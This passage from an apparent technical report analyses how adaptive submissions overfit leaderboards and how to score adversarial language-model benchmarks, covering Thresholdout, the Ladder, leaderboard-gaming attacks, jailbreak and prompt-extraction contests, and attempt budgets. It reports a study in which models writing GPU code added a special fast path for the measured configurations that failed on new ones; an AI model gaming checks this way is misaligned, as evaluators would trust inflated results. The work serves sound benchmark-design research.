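When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, with a threshold of 0.04, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the truth. Among 10,000 random attributes, the 500 strongest chance correlations are mostly between 0.02 and 0.04, so they usually differ from the holdout correlations by less than the threshold. Thresholdout would then return the training value, and the analyst would learn almost nothing about which attributes fitted the holdout. The final classifier's training accuracy would be inflated by more than the threshold, which would reveal the overfitting.

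Dwork and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the labels. The analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout, so the method protected the holdout without hiding everything useful.

Neither experiment tests the formal guarantee. The researchers used smaller parameters than the proof requires, as well as Gaussian noise, which the proof doesn't cover.

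The theorem works only with a holdout large enough that one goal barely changes the score, which rules out small benchmarks. For a maximum error of 10 points, 100 queries and 95% confidence, the proof sets the noise scale σ to only 0.012 percentage points. On a benchmark with 400 goals, one goal changes the score by 0.25 points, about 20 times as much, so noise this small can't hide the change.

### How much test data does privacy save?

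Scoring k entries to within an error of α takes about log(k)/α² test items if the entries are fixed in advance. If entrants adapt to exact scores, the worst case requires about k/α². Bassily and colleagues prove that noisy scores reduce this to about √k/α², ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many scores require only twice as many items.

The obvious alternative to adding noise is to split the holdout into k parts and use a new part for each score. No score then depends on data that influenced the entry, but the number of items has to grow at least in proportion to k. For large enough tests, adding noise must work better than splitting. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that in many realistic settings tests aren't that large.

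The table shows roughly how many scores each method can guarantee to within 10 points, with 95% confidence that all of them are that accurate, however the entrants adapt. The figures for splitting come from Hoeffding's inequality, the figures for rounding come from counting the possible sequences of scores, and the figures for noise come from Jung and colleagues' formula.

| Hidden test items | New part for each score | Rounding to the nearest 2 points | Gaussian noise |
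|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 | 41 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 220 | 410 | 150 |
| 200,000 | 410 | 820 | 560 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,790 | 4,120 | 11,600 |

Noise overtakes splitting at just under 150,000 items and rounding at a little over 300,000. Jung and colleagues improve greatly on earlier bounds, but they acknowledge that the field has had little effect on practice, largely because its guarantees become useful only with enormous datasets.

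Better proofs might not lower the proven limit on error much for simple Gaussian noise. Rogers and colleagues built a worst-case analyst for a test of 5,000 items, and the actual error came within a factor of 2.5 of their proven limit, even with 50,000 queries. For Thresholdout, the gap between the proven limit and the worst error they could cause was much larger. Thresholdout's guarantees may be too pessimistic, or the researchers may not have found the best attack.

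### The n² barrier

Some private methods can accurately answer far more than n² adaptive queries, but they take far too long to run. Dwork and colleagues describe one that handles a number of queries nearly exponential in n, with a running time that grows in proportion to the number of possible test items. There are 2^1000 possible prompts of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast method can stay accurate for much more than n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to order n². Adding simple noise already gives accurate answers to about n² queries, apart from logarithmic factors, so fast methods have little room for improvement.

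The proofs construct an analyst who works out which items are in the hidden test. The analyst knows the source of the items but not which ones the organizer drew. The queries work like the watermarks film studios put in copies to trace leaks. To answer accurately, the mechanism has to rely on its own items, and after enough answers the pattern reveals one of them. The analyst then repeats the process with new queries that exclude this item. Once only a few items remain unknown, the mechanism in effect has a tiny sample, and the analyst can easily find a query that it answers very inaccurately.

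In Hardt and Ullman's version, each item takes about n² queries to find, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman's interactive queries recover nearly all the items with about n² in total. In both versions, the analyst encrypts the queries so that the mechanism can't learn about the source from them. The encryption relies on the cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If each item contains enough data (on the order of n² bits in Steinke and Ullman's result), the limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing power.

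For a benchmark with 400 goals, n² (160,000) is not a safe number of queries. The theorems describe how the limit grows with n, and their guarantees for 400 goals cover only very few scores. The theorems also assume that the mechanism must answer every query accurately. Tracking only the best score so far, as the Ladder does, is easier, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds privacy noise to that design.

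### Checking guesses instead of assuming the worst

Rogers and colleagues developed Guess and Check for analysts who adapt but aren't trying to break the system. It splits the data into two parts. The organizer can use any procedure to guess a score and a margin of error from the first part. The method then compares the guess with the score on the second part and releases the guess if the two are close enough. If they aren't, it releases a rounded score from the second part, and later guesses have to pass a stricter check. A successful check reveals very little, so the method can run for a long time if most guesses are good.

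In simulations, Guess and Check with Gaussian noise answered about 100 times as many queries as the best worst-case bounds for that noise guarantee. It beat both splitting and rounding with 2,000 or more items. With 30,000 items, only four guesses failed in 40,000 queries, and the certified margins were nearly always less than twice the actual error.

The test was fairly easy for the method, because only 199 of the 40,000 queries were difficult, adaptive ones, and the researchers tuned each method's settings to this pattern of queries. A leaderboard where every submission follows from the last would be harder. The margins would still be valid there, but a determined entrant would cause more failed checks and wider margins. Margins that widen in response to such entrants suit a public leaderboard better than a guarantee designed for the case where every entrant is an attacker, although 2,000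 items is still several times the size of HarmBench.

### Private scores for language-model benchmarks

Language-model benchmarks often report several scores, which increases the number of test items needed for private reporting. Allouah and Duchi study leaderboards where users can weight the criteria as they like, so different entries may be best for different users. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches about a constant times log k, the number of test items needed grows with √k, as it does when the organizer has to answer every query. The √k growth remains even if the organizer publishes only the name of an approximately best entry.

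Frontier Ladder, a differentially private mechanism, checks whether a new entry would clearly beat all earlier ones under at least one permitted weighting of the criteria. It adds noise to this check and, if the entry passes, publishes noisy scores on all the criteria. The check must consider every permitted weighting, not just the one in the current query, because a defense that is weak against phishing but strong against malware may look worthless to a user who cares only about phishing, while the next user may care only about malware.

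In Allouah and Duchi's attacks on archived benchmark results, random routers often reached first place without deserving it, which is a reason to want such a mechanism. But those tests restricted feedback without adding noise, so they don't show how well Frontier Ladder would work on a real benchmark.

A simpler precaution is to hide everything except the total score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves AI agents and reveals only the overall pass rate on its holdout. This hides the individual cases but isn't differentially private, because the pass rate is exact.

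The holdouts are also tiny, with 19 cases in the largest and four to eight in most of the others. During one round of improvements, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The paper takes this as evidence that the improvement was general, but 10.5 points is just two cases, so the held-out gain could be luck. Adding noise would make matters worse, because with 19 cases and ε = 0.1, a single private score needs noise with a scale of 53 points, which would hide any real improvement.

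### What noise can protect in a robustness score

A differentially private holdout works best when a defender submits a system to be attacked on hidden goals and gets back a single score. Because that score is an average over goals, the theorems apply if the organizer draws the goals independently and the defender has no other access to them. If the organizer tests a model through the defender's own servers, the defender can read the test prompts in the logs, and noise in the published score no longer protects the goals.

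Most adversarial benchmarks are too small for this to work well. With 400 goals, ten scores and a combined ε of 0.1, simple accounting requires noise with a scale of 25 points on each score. A hidden set of 12,000 prompts would reduce that scale to 0.8 points. But splitting the 12,000 prompts into ten parts would still give a better guarantee, about 5 points compared with about 13 for the best choice of Laplace noise.

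A differentially private holdout needs more noise when some of the benchmark's goals are similar. If a benchmark contains five versions of the same phishing request, a defense that learns to refuse one will probably refuse all five. The organizer then has to hide the effect of the whole group, which takes five times as much noise as hiding the effect of one request.

Differentially private verdicts on individual goals carry almost no information. With ε = 0.1, the organizer can report a single yes-or-no verdict truthfully at most 52.5% of the time. An organizer who wants to tell defenders exactly which attacks succeeded, so that they can fix the weaknesses, should use goals that won't count toward the final score.

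Adding noise to leaderboard scores often doesn't limit what attackers learn, because the target's reply already shows whether the attempt worked. An attacker who asks for a phishing website and receives one doesn't need a score to know the attack succeeded. The transfer theorem doesn't apply here, since it assumes that the attacker learns about the test only through the private mechanism. Hiding the success also wouldn't make the measurement more accurate, because the attack did work on that goal.

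A private holdout can help test whether the attack would also work on other goals. The organizer could ask for an automated attack, run it on hidden goals against a hidden copy of the target, and return only a noisy total score. The attacker could still practice on public goals, but couldn't use the noisy scores to fit the attack closely to the hidden goals.

Even a perfect private holdout guarantees only that a score will carry over to fresh goals under the same conditions. It can't detect that a defense has overfit to the benchmark's judge or its known jailbreaks, because a score inflated in either way would carry over to fresh goals too.

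## Does showing only clear improvements keep a leaderboard accurate?

Showing only clear improvements can keep a leaderboard accurate in theory, provided that the test set is large and entrants can't open extra accounts. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best, which reveals much less about the test set than scoring every entry. The published score can therefore stay close to the true one even after a huge number of submissions. The guarantee is weak for small test sets, and there is little evidence from real contests.

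### A less demanding goal

A differentially private holdout has to give an accurate score for every entry, including the bad ones. But entrants mostly want to know whether they have beaten the previous best, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the leaderboard principle. Blum and Hardt therefore ask only that the best score so far be right. If $R_t$ is the score on display after t submissions, they define the leaderboard error over k submissions, in terms of scores, as

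$$\max_{t\le k}\Big|R_t-\max_{i\le t}s_D(f_i)\Big|$$

Suppose a leaderboard shows 70% for a defender. The leaderboard is accurate by this measure if the defender's best entry so far would withstand about 70% of fresh attacks. The scores of the defender's other entries can remain unknown.

To rank many teams, an organizer can run a separate copy of the algorithm for each team. Another option is to run one copy for each place on the leaderboard and compare a new entry with first place, then second, and so on.

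### The Ladder, step by step

The organizer chooses a step size η, such as 2 percentage points, and starts with no score on display. For each new entry $f_t$, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the test score $s_S(f_t)$ without showing it.
2. If this score is more than η above the displayed score $R_{t-1}$, it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η and displays the result as $R_t$.
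3. Otherwise, it leaves the old score on display, so $R_t=R_{t-1}$.

The first entry always gets a score. Here is what a defender would see over six submissions with a step of 2 points.

| Submission | Hidden test score | Needed for an update | Score on display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3 | any score | 62 |
| 2 | 62.9 | above 64 | 62 |
| 3 | 64.8 | above 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 65.9 | above 66 | 64 |
| 5 | 63.0 | above 66 | 64 |
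| 6 | 69.2 | above 66 | 70 |

The fourth submission scored almost 3 points higher than the fifth, but the defender can't tell which scored higher. On an ordinary leaderboard, the defender would have kept the changes in the fourth submission, even though its higher score may have been luck. But if the fourth submission was a real improvement, the defender gets no credit for it.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, proposes a simpler version that displays the best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, without a separate margin. In the example, it would show 66 instead of 64 after the fourth and fifth submissions and would otherwise match the original.

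### Why a few updates can't reveal much

Every update raises the displayed score by at least η, so there can be at most 1/η updates after the first. With 2-point steps, that limit is 50 updates, even if the entrant submits a million times. The timing of the updates and the new scores are enough to reconstruct everything the entrant saw. Blum and Hardt show that recording them takes at most $(1/\eta+2)\log_2(4k/\eta)$ bits for $k$ submissions.

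The rest of the proof is the counting argument from the worst-case analysis, with a union bound over every entry that some possible history of scores could lead to. The chance that a displayed score is wrong by more than ε + η is at most

$$2\left(\frac{4k}{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta+2}e^{-2\varepsilon^2n}$$

With exact scores, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with k. Here k appears only in the base of the power, so extra submissions cost very little. A smaller step makes the display more precise but permits more updates. Balancing the two, Blum and Hardt get a leaderboard error of order

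$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The Ladder's advantage over splitting the test or rounding the scores grows quickly with the size of the test. Suppose the organizer wants every displayed score to be within 10 points of its true value, with 95% confidence. On 10,000 items, the Ladder with the best choice of step allows about 200 submissions, based on an exact count of its possible histories. Rounding, the better of the two simpler methods, allows 41. On 100,000 items, the Ladder allows more than ten trillion submissions and rounding allows 410.

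Blum and Hardt prove a lower bound on leaderboard error of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ for fixed entries. In the proof, k entries all have a true score of 50%, except for one that is better by ε. An accurate leaderboard has to notice when the better entry arrives. With far fewer than $\log k/\varepsilon^2$ test items, some of the ordinary entries will probably look just as good by luck. The Ladder's error shrinks more slowly than this bound as the test grows, so a better method might exist.

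The hardness results on adaptive queries don't apply to the Ladder because it answers most queries by repeating the previous best score instead of giving an accurate new one.

### Choosing the step automatically

It is hard to pick a good step size before a contest starts, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that needs no settings. The organizer keeps the item-by-item results of the entry on display and subtracts them from those of each new entry. If the average improvement is d and the differences have a standard deviation of s across the n items, the leaderboard updates when

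$$d>\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

It then displays the new score to the nearest 1/n, which for accuracy means the exact score.

This is a paired t-test, a standard check of whether one set of results is better than another on the same items. A new entry needs a smaller lead if it closely resembles the old one. On a test with 4,000 items, for example, it needs a lead of 0.22 points if the two entries get different results on 2% of the items, and 1.1 points if they differ on half.

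The threshold corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15, so roughly 15% of worthless changes would pass. Blum and Hardt call this use of the test primarily heuristic. The test assumes that the new entry is independent of the data, but the entrant chose it after seeing earlier scores. The algorithm also repeats the test for every submission without correcting for the number of tests.

Zheng found an easy way to exploit this. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the entrant first answers yes to half of them and no to the rest. Each later submission swaps one yes with one no. If both new answers are right and both old ones were wrong, the score rises by 2/n. The threshold for a change this small is only about 1.4/n, so the leaderboard displays the higher score. A single corrected answer gains 1/n, which equals its threshold and so doesn't pass. If the correct answers are random, about a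 quarter of the swaps succeed, so on 4,000 questions, 400 submissions would raise the displayed score by about 5 points. With a fixed step of 2 points, the entrant would need to gain more than 80 correct answers at once to learn anything.

### Two experiments

Blum and Hardt tested the automatic version with their boosting attack. They generated 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 for the leaderboard. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack inflated the score more as submissions increased. On the remaining 8,000 labels, the final entry was right about half the time.

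Against the Ladder, the modified attack combined only the answer sheets that had raised the displayed score, since the entrant learned nothing about the others. It inflated the score no more than one would expect from picking the luckiest random sheet. With 400 sheets, that would be about 2.3 points, compared with 7.1 for boosting on an ordinary leaderboard.

The attack fails because records become rare. Among 400 random sheets, only six or seven on average beat all the earlier ones, even without a margin, so the attacker gets very little information for the majority vote. The experiment is less reassuring about attacks designed for the Ladder, such as Zheng's swaps.

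The other experiment tested whether the Ladder would distort the rankings in an honest contest. Blum and Hardt used the automatic version to rescore 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test items and the private one 8,400. The rankings barely changed. In the private top ten, the sixth- and eighth-place entries swapped. In the public top ten, the fifth-place entry fell to seventh, and the two below it each moved up one place.

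Even these small changes are probably due to chance. Blum and Hardt compared the top public entry with each of the next nine on the private data. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

There was also hardly any overfitting for the Ladder to prevent, since scores were slightly worse on the public data than on the private data. The rerun therefore shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking, but not that it improves one. The teams had also chosen their submissions after seeing ordinary Kaggle scores, and might have submitted something else with less feedback.

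### Small test sets

The Ladder can fail badly when the test is small. Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, showed this with a step-forward attack, in which the entrant alters the predictions a little at a time and keeps each change the leaderboard accepts as an improvement. They tried it on simulated data with 120 test items and on Alzheimer's data with 628. The leaderboard could show a mean squared error of about 0.4 for predictions whose true error was about 1. How badly the Ladder failed depended on how strict the significance test was.

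Their solution, LadderBoot, still requires a clear improvement, but it publishes a score computed from a bootstrap sample instead of the exact score. The sample is drawn at random from the test items, with some appearing several times and others not at all. On a test of 120 items, a single bootstrap score for an entry with 50% accuracy typically differs from the exact score by 4 or 5 points, which is enough to hide most small steps.

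Hardt notes that bootstrapping effectively adds noise, which can help in practice, but gives no better theoretical guarantee than the original Ladder. Entrants can also reduce the effect of the noise by submitting repeatedly, so Neto and colleagues recommend capping the number of submissions as well.

### Entrants with several accounts

If the organizer runs one copy of the Ladder per team, an entrant can get around it by opening new accounts. The first entry from an account always gets a score, so someone who uses a new account for every submission sees a score every time. The Ladder then does nothing except round the scores. Zheng extends the proof to an entrant with M accounts and gets an error of order

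$$\left(\frac{M\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The error bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, but it can grow faster with the number of accounts. An entrant who uses eight accounts instead of one can double the bound.

The same problem can arise without cheating. If 200 teams watch each other's public scores and copy whatever works, each team's entries depend on all 200 teams' past scores, much as if one entrant had 200 accounts. Craswell and colleagues worried about this collective overfitting on MS MARCO.

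Running one copy for each place avoids the problem, because new accounts don't create new copies. By the same counting argument, the guarantee then depends on the number of places displayed. An organizer who shows only the top ten gets roughly the guarantee for ten accounts, however many accounts entrants open.

Publishing only exact ranks, without scores, would not be enough. Zheng describes how an entrant could use two accounts to reach a perfect score on yes-or-no questions. The first account submits random answers, and the second submits the same answers with one changed. The ranks show which version is better. The entrant then changes another answer in the better version and submits it from the account that is behind. If that account moves ahead, the change was right. The entrant repeats this until every answer is correct. A Ladder with a fixed step prevents this by treating entries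 with similar scores as tied.

### A million test items

Zheng's strongest practical objection is the amount of data the guarantee requires. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, so guaranteeing an error of 0.01, or one percentage point, takes about a million items, ignoring constants and logarithms. With those included, Zheng's proof requires about 15 million items for 1,000 submissions from a single account at 95% confidence. If the entrant had fixed all 1,000 entries in advance, about 53,000 items would be enough. Few competitions have a million labeled items to spare, and Zheng suggests that those that do might benefit more from giving them to contestants as training data.

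But these are requirements for a guarantee against every possible strategy. Zheng hadn't found an attack that came close to the limit and thought the Ladder might work better than the proof implies. Organizers can also combine the Ladder with daily submission limits and a ban on extra accounts.

### What randomization improves

Hardt's "shaky ladder" adds Laplace noise to the comparison with the previous best and to every published score. It resembles Thresholdout but compares an entry's score with the previous best instead of with the entry's score on a practice set. The noise makes the answers differentially private, and only updates use much of the privacy budget. Since there can be only a few updates, Hardt can keep the noise fairly small and still apply the transfer theorem. The leaderboard error falls from order $n^{-1/3}$ to order $n^{-2/5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

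Hardt's proof gives a better rate than the plain Ladder, but because of constants and logarithms, it would help only on tests far larger than anyone will build. Without those factors, an error of 0.01 would take 100,000 items instead of a million. For a million items and 1,000 submissions, the proof guarantees an error of at most about 36 points, even with the best settings, while the plain Ladder guarantees less than 3 points.

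The practical reason to add noise is an attack that Hardt designed against the Ladder, called the "shifted majority attack". Ordinary boosting fails against the Ladder because random entries soon stop setting records. Hardt's attack avoids this by using easy items whose answers the entrant already knows. The entrant first answers these wrong on purpose, then corrects a few more in each submission while guessing at random on the hard items. The total score keeps rising, so the leaderboard keeps updating. The entrant subtracts the known gain on the easy items to see how well each set of guesses did, then combines the good sets by majority vote.

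Every update uses up at least η worth of easy items, so the entrant gets at most about 1/η useful answers. If half of a 10,000-item test is easy and the step η is 2 points, the entrant gets at most about 25. Even if the leaderboard published exact scores at each update, the vote would gain only about one point on the whole test.

This attack still limits how fast any such leaderboard's error can shrink as the test grows. Hardt proves that the error can't shrink faster than about $n^{-1/3}$ if the scores published after each improvement are close to the exact test scores, as they are in the automatic version. Adding noise to the published scores avoids this limit.

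In simulations that scored answer sheets from −1 (all wrong) to 1 (all right), adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt n$ to the scores mostly neutralized the majority vote. This noise is three times the typical variation between random answer sheets, so the entrant often mistakes bad guesses for good ones and gains only about a third as much. On a test of 10,000 items, its standard deviation would be 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Hardt's proof requires more noise than the simulations needed.

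Hardt also shows why a better rate would be hard to prove. By shifting entries in the same way, an analyst can use any accurate leaderboard to answer a small number of general adaptive queries. A leaderboard with an error below order $n^{-2/5}$ would therefore beat the best known methods for that older problem, which researchers had been unable to improve. Hardt still conjectures that an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ is possible.

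### Clear improvements that don't carry over

Requiring an improvement of any size gives much less protection than requiring one that exceeds a margin. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studies automated searches in which a language model repeatedly revises a program and the search keeps a new version only if it scores higher. Each comparison reveals a single bit, namely which version did better. Gallego proves that k such bits can still inflate a score by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/N}$ on N test items, the same order as the boosting attack with exact scores. The Ladder does better because its margin limits how many times it can report an improvement.

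A margin wouldn't have solved the problem Gallego found. Three leading language models wrote programs for graphics processors in a search that measured speed on a fixed set of configurations. In 53 runs, the final program was clearly faster than the original on those configurations, but in 16 of them (30%), the advantage disappeared or the program gave wrong results on a configuration the search had never used. One program by Claude Opus 4.7 was 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations, enough to pass any reasonable margin, but 10% slower on the new one. It had a special fast path for the measured case.

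These failures are an imperfect measure of adaptive overfitting. The new configurations were often of a different kind from the old ones, and Gallego attributes two of the 16 cases to hardware limits that left no room for improvement. The models also received detailed feedback on each configuration, not just a comparison.

Leaderboards with several criteria have a different problem, because which defense is best depends on how much a user cares about each criterion. Suppose the first defense fails against 10% of phishing attacks and 90% of malware attacks. A second fails against 40% of each, and a third fails against 90% of phishing and 10% of malware. The second is the new best for a user who cares equally about both, and the third is the new best for one who cares only about malware. The leaderboard should update for both, although neither beats the first on every criterion. Allouah and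 Duchi show that the number of such updates can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, which undermines the argument that a leaderboard reveals little because it rarely updates.

In attacks on archived language-model benchmarks, the entrant inflated its score even when the leaderboard showed a total only if it beat the previous record, by any amount. The gap between the best score on the reused questions and the same entry's score on held-out questions was 4.1 points at the 90th percentile, averaged over the benchmarks. When the leaderboard gave feedback on individual tasks, the gap was 8.4 points. Ordinary developers, who don't submit thousands of random entries, would probably cause smaller gaps.

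### Use in real contests

The documented uses of these methods come from DREAM, a series of biomedical prediction contests. In one contest, teams predicted how strongly certain drugs bind to kinases, a family of proteins. *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors* (Cichońska, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2021) reports that teams could submit one entry a day for 60 days under a modified version of LadderBoot. The system resampled the test data 10,000 times to compare each entry with the team's previous one. It returned a new score only if the Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the data favor one entry over the other, was above 3.

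The first round's test set had only 430 drug–kinase pairs, so the organizers had good reason to worry about overfitting. For the final round they used 394 new pairs. The 20 teams that entered both rounds improved, but the new pairs were slightly easier, and the teams' improvement relative to a baseline model was not significant. No group of teams received ordinary scores for comparison, so we can't tell from the contest whether the modified LadderBoot prevented any overfitting.

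In another DREAM contest, which used data from a cancer drug trial, the organizers adopted only the noise. Mason, one of the organizers, announced that teams could make five valid submissions instead of two, but would see the average of ten bootstrap scores instead of the exact score. Averaging ten bootstrap scores reduces the noise to about a third of that in a single one. The cap of five submissions per team probably did more than the noise to prevent overfitting.

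## How should an adversarial benchmark be scored?

An adversarial benchmark should let entrants practice freely, then freeze each entry and score it once, using goals for which the entrant has received no feedback. This keeps the final score free of adaptive overfitting, no matter how many practice scores the entrant saw. Several contests have used parts of this design, but none of those described here combined all of them, so the case for the full design rests partly on inference.

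### How many goals are enough?

The first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had 41 scenarios. Suppose researchers fix 100 entries in advance and score them all on 41 goals. The union bound gives a 95% margin of error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\times 100/0.05)}{2\times 41}}\approx 0.32$$

An entry that scores 50% could have a true success rate anywhere from 18% to 82%. This range comes from a conservative bound, but a normal approximation narrows the margin only from 32 points to about 27.

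The Ladder, which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, doesn't give a useful guarantee at this size. For 100 adaptive submissions, Blum and Hardt's bound on its error is above 100 points whatever step size the organizer chooses. Counting the possible score histories exactly still gives a bound above 70 points.

The table gives 95% margins from the same formula for larger sets of goals.

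| Unseen goals | One frozen entry (points) | 100 entries fixed in advance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 21 | 32 |
| 100 | 14 | 20 |
| 400 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 12,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Perfect scores need the same caution. A defense that withstands attacks on all 41 goals could still fail on up to 7% of new goals, at 95% confidence. With 400 goals and no failures, that limit falls to 0.7%.

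Comparing two entries takes fewer goals if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose two attacks get different results on 30% of goals, and one has a true success rate 10 percentage points higher. About 230 shared goals give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each attack had its own set and both succeeded about half the time, each set would need about 390 goals.

Making more attempts on each goal is a poor substitute for adding goals. Let $p_i$ be the chance of success on goal i, with variance τ² across goals. With r independent runs on each of n goals, the average success rate has variance

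$$\frac{\tau^2}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nr}$$

More runs per goal shrink only the second term. If the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten runs on each of 41 goals give a margin of about 10 points. One run on each of 410 goals takes the same number of attempts and gives a margin of about 5 points. Even unlimited runs on the 41 goals would leave a margin of 9 points, because the organizer might have picked unusually easy or hard goals.

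The parts of the design have different kinds of support.

| Part of the design | Basis |
|---|---|
| Score a frozen entry once on unseen goals | Proved, if the goals are independent draws from one source |
| Use fresh runs and a second judge | Tested: each has exposed successes that didn't hold up |
| Report several attempt budgets beside plain repetition | Tested: rankings can change with the budget |
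| Attack each defense adaptively | Tested: most of 12 published defenses failed |
| Give Ladder-style feedback on a few hundred goals | Inference: the proved guarantee is too weak to rely on |
| Keep related attacks out of both practice and final pools | Inference |
| Combine all of these | Inference |

### Separating practice from the final test

Google Brain ran an early contest of this kind at NeurIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. Entrants received 1,000 images for development and could join three practice rounds, but only a final round on 5,000 secret images counted (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). The organizers collected images that had never appeared in public datasets and ran the entrants' programs themselves.

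Attacks couldn't query the defenses, so the contest tested only whether attacks transferred to unknown classifiers. The entries' lead over the baselines grew in each round. But entrants kept submitting new programs, so we can't tell from this trend how closely they had fitted the practice images.

A later contest changed more of the conditions between stages. According to *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), attackers first practiced on 5,000 images, then had seven days with 5,000 others and a different target model. Finalists submitted their attack programs, which the organizers ran on another 5,000 private images. People scored the successful results, and those scores decided the ranking. However, all the images came from ImageNet's public validation set, so entrants could have practiced on the private ones without knowing it.

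For language models, what the organizer should freeze depends on what the team claims. If the team claims that one prompt template works on many goals, the organizer can freeze the template and insert each new request. If the team claims that its method adapts to each target, the organizer should freeze the whole procedure, including its code, models, settings and budget. During the final test, the procedure may still read the target's replies, as a live attacker could, but not the judge's verdicts.

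A contest at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine learning security came close to this for language models. Teams first built defenses to stop a chatbot from revealing a six-character secret, according to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024). Attackers could then explore every defense freely, with random secrets, before trying to extract a fixed secret in chats that counted toward their score.

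The new secret made any string learned during practice useless. But the defenses and the type of goal stayed the same, so a good score showed that an attack worked again on a familiar target but didn't show that it would work for a different goal. The two stages also overlapped, so an attacker who failed in a scored chat could go back to exploring and return with a better attack. A strict final test would end exploration before scoring began.

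### Counting attempts

The SaTML contest charged attackers for each scored chat. Before bonuses and adjustments, a team that extracted a secret earned

$$\max(0,\ 1050-50\times\text{number of chats})$$

An attack that broke a defense in one chat earned 1,000 points, and one that needed 21 chats earned nothing. This rewards efficiency, but it combines how many defenses an attack breaks and how quickly it breaks them into one number. An attack that breaks every defense in 11 chats averages 500 points per defense, and so does an attack that breaks half the defenses in one chat and never breaks the others. Which is more dangerous depends on how many tries a real attacker gets.

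Counting chats understates the effort behind some successes, because a team could send many messages in a single chat for the same 50 points. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of successful chats and about 6% of unsuccessful ones.

FAR.AI instead measures the cost of an attack in dollars, which allows comparisons between attacks that use very different numbers of queries. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that an attacker using FAR.AI's tools could find a reliable jailbreak covering every tested area of misuse on Grok 4.5 for $58. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. But these estimates assume an attacker with little skill, and for some models expertise raised the number of reliable jailbreaks about tenfold.

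A score at a single attempt budget can leave the success rate at other budgets very uncertain. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results, lists the chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure for chemical misuse is 1.4%. If attempts are independent, the success rate within 50 attempts could be anywhere from 1.4% to 51%, depending on how much the goals differ in difficulty.

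It is better to publish success rates for several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 50 attempts, next to the results of simply repeating the plain request. The organizer can get all of these from one set of runs by making all 50 attempts on every goal and judging the saved responses afterward. If the attempts are independent and c of N succeed on a goal, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

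$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If two of 50 attempts succeed, the formula gives a 4% chance of success in one attempt and a 36% chance of at least one success in ten. The formula doesn't work for an attack that learns from earlier replies, because its later attempts may be stronger. For such an attack, the organizer should instead count the goals it reaches within its first k attempts.

### A worked example

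In a hypothetical example, a benchmark has 60 practice goals and 400 unseen goals from the same source, and allows each attack 50 attempts per goal. A team tries 40 versions of its attack on the practice goals and submits the best one.

| Test | Goals reached | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice result, original judge | 51 of 60 | 85% |
| Practice goals, fresh runs, original judge | 43 of 60 | 72% |
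| Unseen goals, original judge | 232 of 400 | 58% |
| Unseen goals, both judges accept the same response | 196 of 400 | 49% |
| Unseen goals on an unseen target, both judges | 88 of 400 | 22% |

The team's exploratory score, which an ordinary leaderboard would have published, is 85%. Its confirmed score is 49%, with a margin of about 7 points.

Luck in the practice runs probably explains most of the drop from 85% to 72%. The next drop, to 58%, suggests the team fitted its attack to the practice goals. But with only 60 practice goals, the margin of error on that 14-point drop is about 12 points, so its true size is very uncertain. On another 36 goals, the second judge rejected every response the original judge had accepted. People should check a sample of those responses, because the second judge may be wrong.

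A rival team reaches 47 practice goals (78%) and 228 unseen ones (57%) under both judges. The two attacks get different results on 112 of the unseen goals, where only the rival succeeds on 72 and only the other attack succeeds on 40. The rival therefore leads by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. It should rank first, although it was 7 points behind on the practice goals.

The organizer also reports the first team's results for several budgets, using both judges and the unseen goals.

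| Attempts per goal | Original target, attack | Original target, plain requests | Unseen target, attack | Unseen target, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 34% | 11% | 12% | 6% |
| 50 | 49% | 27% | 22% | 16% |

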